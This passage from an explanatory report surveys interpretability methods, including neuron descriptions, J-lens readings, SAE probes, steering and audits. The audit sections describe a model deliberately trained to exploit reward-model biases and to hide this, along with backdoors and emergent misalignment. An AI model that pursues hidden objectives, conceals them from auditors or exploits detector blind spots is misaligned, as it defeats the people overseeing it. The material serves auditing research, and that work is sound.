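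Software agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire anywhere in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when distinguishing text that activated the neuron from random text.

The figure sounds better than it is, because neurons fire rarely. Suppose that a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and that the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Out of 100,000 ordinary passages, the neuron fires on 100, and the judge identifies 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 passages. The chance that the neuron really fires on a flagged passage is

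$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019$$

or about 2%. There are more than 50 false alarms for every correct one, and the ratio depends heavily on how rare the neuron's firing is:

| The neuron fires on | False alarms for each true hit |
|---|---|
| 1 passage in 10 | 0.5 |
| 1 passage in 100 | 5 |
| 1 passage in 1,000 | 53 |
| 1 passage in 10,000 | 526 |

The judge's mistakes may not be spread so evenly, and an accuracy figure alone doesn't show how they are split. If the test used equal numbers of both kinds of passage, the result could range from no false alarms, if every mistake was a missed firing, to about 100 for each hit, if every mistake was a false alarm.

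Running the model shows exactly where a neuron fires, so no judge is needed for that. The calculation matters for someone who has only the catalogue and wants to know what kind of text a neuron responds to. Random text is also an easy comparison. Goodfire gives the example of a neuron for Colorado, and almost any reader could tell a passage about Colorado from a random one about cooking. It would be harder to say whether the neuron also fires on text about Utah, or on a novel set in the Rocky Mountains that never names the state.

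In a more demanding test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, put the simulated activations in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulations repaired 73% of the damage they could have repaired. In 2023, OpenAI thought a similar measure would take too much compute to run on every neuron.

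The score divides the damage the simulation undoes by the most that could be undone, not by the total damage. Suppose that switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and that at most 0.008 of this can be undone. A score of 73% would then mean that the simulation undid about 0.0058, or 58% of the total. The result also applies only where the neuron fires strongly, which Tigges and colleagues define as above the 97th percentile of its activations on the positive side or below the 3rd on the negative side. The result is still impressive, because the simulation has to get the activation strength roughly right on particular tokens, and the score, unlike a simple correlation, takes the model's output into account.

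Using the agents' descriptions, a model also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A safety team could use this method to look for inputs that activate a worrying neuron but might not appear in an ordinary dataset. Like other checks of this kind, though, it can't reveal a meaning that the description leaves out.

All of these results need a comparison with random directions, and the paper includes a set of such baselines. Researchers usually make a random direction by adding up the activations of many neurons with random weights. They treat the total as one neuron's activation and put it through the same procedure as the real neurons. If random directions had equally tidy modes and equally accurate descriptions, the tidiness would come from the text or the method, and the results would give no reason to prefer neurons as the unit of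 analysis. This could happen, since annotators in the BERT study found patterns for random directions as often as for individual neurons. The paper's abstract gives its 95% and 73% without the matching figures for random directions, so readers can't tell from the abstract alone how much of either score is due to the neurons.

### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Most descriptions of neurons cover what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead studied what each neuron contributes to the model's output. This should be easier to describe, because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector to the residual stream. But the vector is hard to interpret because it is just a list of numbers, and later layers transform it before the model produces a word.

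They translated the vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that Anthropic researchers had introduced earlier in the year. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a system changes when someone changes each input slightly. For each layer, the J-lens gives the average effect that changes in the residual stream have on the model's eventual outputs, as thezvi, in *No Space Like J-Space*, explains. Researchers calculate a Jacobian at a large number of token positions and take the average. Writing $\bar{J}$ for the average at the neuron's layer, the reading for a neuron is, in simplified form,

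$$\bar{J}\, w_{\text{out}}$$

which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with high numbers are those that the neuron makes more likely when its activation is positive.

The toy neuron from the start of this report had the output vector (0, 0.1, −0.2). Suppose the lens has the row (1, 2, −3) for "ship" and the row (0, 1, 1) for "tax". The neuron's reading is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for "ship" and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for "tax". An activation of 5.28 therefore raises the score of "ship" by about 4.2 and lowers that of "tax" by about 0.5. An activation of −5.28 lowers "ship" and raises "tax" by the same amounts.

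Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy values from some token positions corrupt the lens's average. They built a new version, the J++ lens, which sorts the model's internal states into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It was better at revealing the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning in their tests, though they describe the work as preliminary. A neuron's effect in a particular context may also differ from the average. And since Anthropic designed the lens to find things the model can put into words, it may reveal little about a neuron that does something like counting.

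Shone and Dunlap's main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Transluce's catalogue. It fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". By the usual standard it would still be classed as polysemantic, because the prompts are about unrelated subjects. Transluce's description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. Only negative activations occur while the neuron's gate is open, so it adds "John" through its negative pole, and anyone who read the output vector without reversing its sign would have got the effect backwards.

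A neuron like this would be a problem if its output vector stood for two unrelated things, such as "John" and "purple", because it would then push the model towards "purple" whenever it fired to promote "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is one of the best results in favour of neurons, though it too depends on what a judge considers unrelated. It's also compatible with neurons firing on all sorts of unrelated text, as this one does.

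The example is less reassuring for an auditor. If she wants to know whether the model's computation involves hacking, she can't find out just from seeing a neuron add "John", because it does the same for scripture. She would need to know both what activated the neuron and what it added. Removing it to make the model worse at cracking passwords might also make the model worse at answering questions about the New Testament.

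Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Earlier research had suggested that a model represents a concept differently from one layer to another, so a vector that means "John" in layer 10 might mean something else in layer 20. The new finding makes a catalogue more useful, because people can compare what neurons in different layers add without a separate dictionary for each layer.

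Shone and Dunlap also studied how the model recalls facts. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable. This fits with the earlier work of Huang and colleagues, who found no task on which swapping a single neuron was enough.

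It also shows that even if a catalogue usually gives a clear meaning for a given neuron, someone who looks up a concept may get a long list of neurons and can't be sure that the list is complete. Safety teams mostly start with a concept, such as nerve agents or deception. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests neurons on safety tasks.

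### The dispute over "one job"

Researchers outside Goodfire were generally interested but much less excited than the headlines implied. thezvi quotes Evžen Wybitul, who noticed that people at OpenAI from outside interpretability were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, said the essay was fine. Nanda complained more specifically that the notion of a single meaning was loose.

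It can be hard to say whether a neuron represents one concept or several. One of Cammarata's language neurons tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative, which could count as one concept or four. The neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" is similarly ambiguous, as is Goodfire's Colorado neuron, which in rare cases responds to tornadoes. A strict judge would count two meanings in each of these two neurons, but a lenient one could point out that "diy" links "iy" to "do it yourself" and that Colorado has tornadoes.

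Cammarata replies that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", since it means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. The V-shape neuron is a fair example. Taken too far, this reply would make his view impossible to refute, because every failure to find a theme could be blamed on the observer. He partly avoids this by listing superposition as a possible cause and admitting that he doesn't understand some poles. He also thinks the exact number of meanings matters much less than why they share a neuron. He considers a neuron with two or three related meanings harmless, because the meanings are similar to the network.

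*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, an ICML 2026 paper, suggests that some of this disagreement is about words. It points out that researchers use at least five criteria for a unit with a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects one concept, it has a short description, it has a single causal role, or nobody can split it into smaller parts. A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The "John" neuron seems to have a single causal role, and its output has a short description. But it fires on both hackers' software and the Gospels, which are not a coherent set of inputs, and it would not reliably detect either. Nanda could therefore call it polysemantic, and Shone and Dunlap could call it clean, without disagreeing about what it does.

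The disagreement over weak activations is not just about words. Cammarata accepts that the share of neurons with one job changes with how far down one looks. His neuron for Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. An invented version of his Titanic neuron shows how much can depend on the cut-off. Suppose that it fires on 10,000 tokens in a million:

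| Subject of the text | Tokens | Activation on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Titanic* | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Other sea voyages | 900 | 4 | 3,600 |
| Steam engines | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 |

A researcher who counts only activations above half the maximum will see a neuron that responds only to the *Titanic*. Taking the strongest 0.1% of tokens will also show other voyages, and taking the strongest 1% will show all three subjects. The *Titanic* accounts for only 7% of the neuron's total activity, so a label based on its strongest activations would be misleading about most of the rest.

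Goodfire's ablation experiment is a good answer to this. If the model predicts text almost as well without its weakest activations, most of them can't matter much for ordinary text, whatever they respond to. Tigges and colleagues found that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. But a small average drop in performance on ordinary text is poor evidence about rare situations, which are where a safety team would most want to know what the weak activations do.

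Cammarata opposes using one cut-off for all neurons. He prefers to rely on each neuron's own range and to treat neurons differently according to their depth and role. This is a sensible way to explore a network, but two careful people following his advice could audit the same 500 neurons and report quite different percentages.

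## Neurons and features against simpler methods

Testing neurons and features on practical tasks avoids much of the argument about what they mean, because auditors who may always disagree about how many neurons have one job can still agree on how many harmful messages a detector caught. Practical tasks also allow a comparison with whatever a safety team would otherwise have used. Most comparisons so far concern steering or detection (flagging text of a certain kind, such as requests for help with a crime).

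The competing methods need different things before they can start, which makes fair comparisons difficult:

| Method of detection | Labelled examples | Other preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | None | A list of suspicious words |
| Similarity search | None | A description of the text wanted, and a model that measures how close two texts are in meaning |
| Probe | Some, often hundreds | Access to the model's internal state |
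| SAE feature chosen by its description | None | The same access, a trained SAE and descriptions of its features |
| Neuron chosen by its description | None | The same access and descriptions of the neurons |

### Features and probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a passage. Many of the questions have nothing to do with safety, but the researchers chose conditions that a safety team would recognise, such as very few examples or unreliable labels. They expected SAEs to help most in these conditions, because if features already stand for concepts, a probe built on them should have less to learn.

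Each probe predicted the answer from the internal state of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, at the last token of the text. For the ordinary probes, the researchers used five standard methods, from logistic regression, which fits a single direction, to small neural networks. For the SAE probes, they converted the state into feature activations, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and ran logistic regression on those features.

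The SAEs and the ordinary methods were tested with the same labelled examples. There were more ordinary methods to choose from, but far more compute had gone into the SAEs. Google used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute to produce its Gemma Scope collection of SAEs, and renting that much compute would cost more than $200,000. A laptop can fit a logistic regression to a thousand examples in seconds.

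The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods improved performance. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on one set of held-out examples, then measured it on another, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets when SAE probes were available, and average performance was slightly lower than without them.

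Adding SAE probes as an option can make results worse because the choice between probes is based on a limited sample. If an ordinary probe would score 0.90 in the long run and an SAE probe 0.88, the SAE probe may still score higher on a few hundred examples, and choosing it would lower the long-run score by 0.02.

The harder conditions did not change the result:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
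|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Covariate shift | Test text unlike the training text, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because mislabeled or unrepresentative held-out examples would be a poor basis for choosing a method.

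The last row matters most for safety, because attackers can change how they phrase a request. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99 (the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example). When the sentences were translated into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase. A safety team that relied on a feature like this to catch dangerous requests could miss the same requests in another language, and the feature's description would not reveal the problem.

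### How a weak baseline can produce a win

An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why. The Anthropic researchers had used only one dataset. Their SAE probe used each feature's highest activation on any token in the passage, and their baseline probe used the highest value of each entry in the residual stream. But a single entry of the residual stream has no particular meaning, so its highest value gives the probe little information.

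Kantamneni's team tried both versions on 60 datasets. When the SAE probes could use every token and the ordinary probes only the last one, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. The researchers then gave the ordinary side a better way to use the whole passage. With $x_t$ for the internal state at token $t$, this probe's score is

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

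Training sets both $q$ and $v$. The vector $v$ measures whether a token suggests "yes", and $q$ determines how much weight the token gets. If a request turns dangerous at its third word and ends politely, this probe can give the third word most of the weight. When this probe was added to the baselines, the SAE probes' share of wins dropped to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from the weakness of the earlier baseline.

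The features did help the researchers find faults in the datasets. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, but its output often didn't match the labels in a well-known collection of grammar judgements. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgement differed from 25% of the labels. On sentences with wrong labels, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because a probe trained on wrong labels learns some of the errors. This is an advantage of units that nobody has fitted to the labels. However, the researchers later found that logistic regression also picked out many of the wrong labels, so it could have led them to the same discovery.

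In another of their examples, a feature that identified Italian places with a score of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who searched a catalogue of the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed one of the best detectors in the dictionary. The researchers found it because they chose features for the SAE probes by their activity on labelled examples, not by their descriptions. The study is therefore good evidence about features as inputs to a probe, but it doesn't show how well people could do by choosing features from descriptions alone.

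### Harmful intent, and the case for searching without labels

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a negative result on a task closer to safety. The team trained detectors to recognise harmful intent in users' messages, then tested them on kinds of message absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on these new kinds. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probes on the new kinds of message. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, and training them further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

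After this and related work, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as a tool. Nanda, its leader, was also senior author on the study with 113 datasets, so the two results are not fully independent. Both support training a probe when developers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it.

Defenders of SAEs reply that this is the wrong test, because a probe can only find what someone has thought to label, whereas an SAE groups a model's internal states without labels. Some researchers compare SAEs to clustering, which gives a quick first view of unfamiliar data. The groups may be oddly drawn and some may be missing, but one of them could suggest a problem that nobody had considered. A researcher could then collect examples and train a probe for it.

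Another version of the reply is about problems that people have thought of but cannot isolate with data. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave an example in 2024, when they published a method called SHIFT. They used a classifier trained to guess people's professions from short biographies, on data in which profession and gender always went together. If every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, a classifier can get every answer right by detecting gender. More examples of the same kind won't help, because gender matches profession in those too. A classifier that relies on gender will be right only half the time on data with equal numbers of men and women in both jobs.

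With SHIFT, a person reads the descriptions of the features that the classifier relies on, decides which ones concern gender, and switches them off. The person can do this without any biographies of male nurses, which would not be possible with the labels alone. But the task turned out to be easier than it looked, since a simple method that deletes telltale words also performs well on it.

The same difficulty could arise with deception. One model might give people the answer they already believe, while another gives the answer it has worked out to be true. If developers can label only questions whose answers they know, the two models will give the same answer on every labelled example. Developers then cannot tell which behaviour a probe trained on those examples detects, but they could tell the two apart with a correct description of the internal mechanism.

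Sceptics answer that developers could usually break the tie with better data. They could find examples of male nurses, or hire specialists to label questions that the usual staff get wrong. This is often true, so SAEs have to cost less than collecting that data. The sceptics' argument becomes less convincing as models start to answer questions that no available specialist can check.

### Neurons as detectors

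The Anthropic Fellows study from November 2026 tested whether neurons can detect harmful text without any labels. Shone and Dunlap had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose the neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, its automatic description, and its J-lens reading, which shows what the neuron adds to the model's output. They then used the chosen neurons' activations as the detector's output, with no further training.

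These neurons generally outperformed keyword search and similarity search, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Keyword and similarity search also use no labels, so that comparison is fair as far as data goes, although the neurons had the advantage of access to the model's internals and an existing catalogue. The classifiers had labels that the neurons lacked, so their better results are expected and don't mean that neurons contain less information about harm.

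A neuron could outperform a list of keywords. A keyword filter for poisoning will flag a worried parent whose child has swallowed bleach and miss someone who asks how to make sure a relative "never wakes up". A neuron in the middle layers can respond to what the words mean together, because attention has already carried information between them.

A stronger alternative would be a language model that reads each message and judges whether it is harmful. It needs no labels, and anyone can change its instructions in plain English. Neurons and probes both take less compute, because they use activations the model already computes while processing the message, and a probe adds only one multiplication of two lists of numbers.

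Descriptions may be most useful to people with a handful of labelled examples. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. An auditor with five harmful passages and five harmless ones could look for a neuron that activates more on every harmful passage than on any harmless one. A neuron that ranked the passages at random would manage this once in 252 attempts, since there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten come out on top. Across the whole model, that gives

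$$\frac{458{,}752}{252} \approx 1{,}820$$

neurons with a perfect record by luck alone. With ten passages of each kind, the expected number falls to about 2.5, and with fifteen to 0.003. Real neurons are not random or independent of one another, so these figures are rough. Still, at ten examples the auditor badly needs some other way to rule neurons out, and a decent description provides one. At thirty, the examples can do most of the work, and by then she might also have enough to train a useful probe.

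### Steering with prompts, features and neurons

For steering, the obvious baseline is to tell the model what to do. Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude got a great deal of attention in 2024, but anyone could have asked an ordinary Claude to mention the bridge in every reply. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that includes this comparison. It gives each method a concept and an ordinary user request, and checks whether the method can work the concept into the model's reply without spoiling it. A judge model rates the reply from 0 to 2 on three things: how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it follows the request ($r$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

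$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

with a score of 0 if any of the three is 0. A reply with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. One that praises the Golden Gate Bridge in fluent prose but ignores a request for a soup recipe gets 2, 0 and 2, so it scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. This matters because steering often involves a trade-off. *AxBench* cites several earlier studies in which SAEs, along with some other steering methods, gained control over a model at the expense of its abilities.

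Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. SAEs and prompting were compared fairly in terms of labels, since both started from a short statement of the concept. Prompting also took far less compute because it required no dictionary. Fine-tuning had an advantage over SAEs because it could learn from example replies that contained the concept.

*Steering LLMs?*, a reply published in May 2026, blamed the features' labels rather than the features themselves. It replaced the labels that Neuronpedia supplied with labels chosen by another method. SAEs then steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights and was one of the baselines in *AxBench*. The features could already steer the model, but people looking for a concept had been directed to the wrong ones. The result favours SAEs but undermines feature catalogues,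 whose users depend on the labels. Prompting had beaten fine-tuning in the original benchmark, so matching LoRA does not make SAEs the best steering method.

Shone and Dunlap found that adding the output vectors of selected neurons to the residual stream steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. It also took less preparation, since the trained methods needed examples or a dictionary.

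Neurons may have done better at steering than at detection because detection depends on when a neuron fires, while steering depends only on what it adds, which Shone and Dunlap found to be much tidier. Their "John" neuron would be useless for detecting password cracking, but it could work very well for making a model say "John". An engineer who used it this way would usually add the steering vector at every token, though, and so lose the neuron's own timing.

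This also helps explain why the result differs from the 2023 experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which neurons chosen by description were mostly no better than random ones for changing a model's answers. Those descriptions covered only what made the neurons fire, whereas the Fellows also had J-lens readings.

Matching trained steering methods is less impressive if prompting beats them all. Steering with neurons is most attractive when a prompt is unsuitable, for instance when a tester suspects that the model will detect the instruction and change its behaviour because of it. In that situation neurons should be compared with other methods that act on the model's internal state, and they appear to perform about as well.

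### 884,736 answers to one question

The Neuron Persona Library, an online catalogue, shows how much output neuron steering can generate. Its makers took a model with 442,368 MLP neurons, pushed each one separately, first up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. This produced 884,736 replies. In 34,220 of them, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Visitors can search these personas, or click on a dot in an atlas of the model's layers to read the reply for that neuron. The makers have also applied the procedure to other models.

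The library does support one modest claim, that pushing a single neuron is sometimes enough to change what a model says it is. This result was not guaranteed, because Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping one neuron's value was enough. But they used values the neuron had taken on real prompts, and a deliberate push can go outside that range.

The personas may not reveal anything about the neurons, because a push in any direction might unsettle a model enough that it sometimes claims to be a sea captain. The library also contains 35,074 off-topic replies, slightly more than the number of personas, so many of the pushes seem to have disturbed the model generally. The natural control is to push in random directions with the same strength. Ten thousand such pushes, about 1% of the work already done, would measure the rate of personas to within about 0.4 percentage points. If random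 pushes also produced personas about 3.9% of the time, the result would not depend on pushing single neurons.

Each entry also rests on one reply to one question, and the model might answer "Tell me about yourself" differently. If pushing a neuron makes the model say it is a Victorian governess, the neuron might be connected with governesses, the nineteenth century, or strictness. To find out which, someone would have to predict what the neuron does elsewhere, such as whether it fires when the model reads *Jane Eyre*, and then check. For most of the 34,220 personas, nobody has stated such a prediction, so the catalogue has mostly collected material for hypotheses without testing them.

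Anthropic's work on persona vectors proceeded in the opposite order. According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*, the researchers started with a trait such as sycophancy and compared the model's internal activity when it did and did not show the trait. They used the difference, a direction in that activity, to predict which training examples would make a model more sycophantic, more inclined to invent facts, or "evil". In a large collection of real conversations, the method picked out examples that looked harmless to people or that a language-model judge had failed to flag.

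This is Anthropic's own account of its method, but it includes three things the library lacks: a prediction that could fail, a decision that depends on that prediction (whether to train on the data), and a comparison with a simpler method, which missed some of the cases. The method also doesn't use a catalogue of neurons. A persona vector is a direction built from contrasting examples, so it is much closer to a probe than to a labelled part of the model.

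### What it is worth to need no labels

Persona vectors also challenge the main argument for using neurons, which is that they don't require labeled examples. Anthropic says it can automatically extract a vector for any trait with a clear definition. If software can generate the contrasting examples from that definition, a safety team can train a detector without anyone labeling data. The generated examples may not resemble what real users write, and both SAE probes and ordinary probes can fail on unfamiliar text. But a search through neuron descriptions also has only a definition to start from.

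It is also doubtful that describing neurons saves money. Transluce spent about $21,000 on its catalogue of Llama-3.1-8B. If a thousand labelled examples cost $100, the same sum would buy a thousand examples for each of 210 subjects. Those labels could be reused with the next model, whereas someone would have to describe the new model's neurons from scratch. The exception is a fine-tuned version of the same model, since Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in earlier training.

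For a known harm with a good set of examples, neurons have no demonstrated advantage over simpler methods. A company that wants to block requests for nerve agents should train a classifier, and one that wants a more polite model should first try prompting it to be polite. Neurons are more useful at the start of an investigation, when an auditor has a suspicion and a finished catalogue of neurons but no examples. She can have a rough detector within minutes, see which passages trigger it, and use the best of them to train a better detector.

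Neurons may be even more valuable to an auditor who doesn't know which fault to look for, and so can't collect examples of it. According to Shone and Dunlap, neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

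## Audits of models with a known fault

Shone and Dunlap could tell that their auditor had found hidden behaviours because they used models trained to have them. Researchers call a model like this a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The experimenter knows the fault, and the auditor has to find it.

Audits of models with a known fault are the closest thing to a test of safety insight among the kinds of evidence about neurons and features. When auditors find nothing wrong with a released model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditors missed something. With a model organism, the experimenter knows what fault was planted and can check the auditor's report against it. The experimenter can also give the same model to a second auditor who has only simpler tools, to see whether the complicated ones were needed. If the planted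 fault is serious enough, the auditor has to answer the same question a company faces before a release.

### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known model organism comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in March 2025. Developers often train a model by using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers, so that it learns to give answers that score well. Reward models have biases, so a model can end up giving answers that score well but serve its users badly. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even at its users' expense.

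*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of the training. In the first, the model read invented documents about a fictional scientific paper, supposedly by a group at the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

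Marks and colleagues used the other five preferences as a check. They found that the model also acted on preferences it had never been rewarded for, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it was trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

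The game could not show that interpretability made the difference, because the successful teams could search the model's training text as well as look inside the model. The fourth team could do neither. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If exactly one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

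The successful teams' techniques included examining SAE features, searching the training data, and trying to provoke the model into revealing its fault. A later study by Bricken and colleagues helps show how much the features contributed. They replaced the human teams with an AI agent that had access to an SAE. The agent could succeed when the SAE had been trained on the same data as the faulty model, but it failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents.

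Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that SAEs may work here as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. If so, they should be compared with an ordinary search engine, which requires far fewer resources. The features did help auditors, but the evidence suggests that access to the training data mattered more.

Needing the training data to find a fault is a serious limitation for real audits. Outside auditors rarely get to see a company's training data, and even the company may not find the cause there. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the data responsible for a fault might be extremely rare, or that no specific data might be responsible.

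### Turning internal states into text

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the same game with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It writes a few short paragraphs describing the whole residual stream at one layer and one token, rather than individual neurons or features.

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an internal state $h$ and writes a text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the state. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt state $\hat{h}$ close to the original. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

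$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average state. A tool that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20–40% of the error from always returning the average.

The idea resembles OpenAI's 2023 test of neuron descriptions, but an NLA writes a new text for every internal state, so it doesn't need a catalogue. The training doesn't directly reward the text for being true or even readable. The researchers first had to teach both models to work with summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the verbalizer produced nonsense. Even after training, NLAs made false claims at a substantial rate about the passage the model was reading, for example by inventing a quotation. They were more reliable about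 general themes than about details.

For the benchmark, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the faulty Haiku model. It could talk to the model and, depending on the version of the test, could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents. The agent succeeded if its report went beyond listing odd habits and established that the model had information about reward-model biases as a known phenomenon and was exploiting them.

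Anthropic gives the success rates for agents without training data, and the paper describes the other results:

| What the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | Under 3%, even with other interpretability tools | 12–15% |
| Only the first-stage data, which included the invented documents | Search alone did well | No benefit |
| All the training data | Lower than with an NLA | Higher than without one |

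SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions. The agents found features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the idea that connected them.

In the second row, agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that could search everything, because those with more data mostly looked in the later stages, where they expected a fault to come from. Agents limited to the early data often found the invented documents almost at once with a simple search for "reward model", which made an NLA almost a distraction.

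The first row is the best evidence in this game for looking inside a model. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found texts that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The agent had very rarely succeeded through conversation alone, and it had no training data to search. The result meets most of the report's conditions for insight, although the model was artificial and the tool did not use neurons or features.

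Even so, the agents failed at least 85% of the time. Repeating the audit would help, since ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 72–80% of the time at success rates of 12–15%, compared with at most 26% of the time at a rate of 3%. The experimenters knew which report was right, but a company with ten reports on a real model, nine of them wrong, would have to work out which one to believe. The success rates also come from a model that had a fault, so they don't show how often an agent would report a sinister motive in a model that had none.

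The researchers read the model's internal state just before its midpoint because earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. A real auditor would not have that help. When the researchers trained NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the texts mentioned particular biases but not the idea of reward-model bias, so an auditor who picked that layer could have missed the answer.

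There is also some doubt about where the NLA's texts came from. The verbalizer began as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights contained traces of the invented documents. It sometimes named the Oxford study even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" The name may have come from the internal state or from the verbalizer's own training. One way to find out would be to feed the verbalizer internal states from an ordinary Haiku model, because those states should contain nothing about the study. The source matters a lot to anyone who wants to treat the texts as a record of what the model was computing at a given moment, but less to the auditor, since the clue was correct either way.

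Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause to the grading rules because they thought the earlier grader gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals. Two of them marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until the automatic grader agreed with them, then froze the rules and applied them to every run. This procedure is sensible, but the grading would be more convincing if people who had not built the tool had written the rules.

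### Comparing a finetuned model with its original

In the first of their two case studies, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original model, and reported that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Finetuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small, specialised dataset.

The comparison is possible because finetuning changes a network's weights but not its layout. Neuron 2760 in layer 28, for example, stays in the same position. It also tends to keep its old function, so an auditor can look up its existing description. An auditor who uses features instead must either keep the original model's dictionary, which may have no entry for the new behaviour, or train another one, whose features may not match the old ones.

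The study used model organisms of three kinds, which test an auditor in quite different ways:

- A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then does something else.
- In emergent misalignment, a model finetuned on one narrow kind of bad data begins to behave badly in general. A model trained on harmful medical advice, for example, may give a disturbing reply to someone who only says that they are bored.
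- In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems to have nothing to do with the trait. A model that has been made to love owls can pass this on through lists of numbers.

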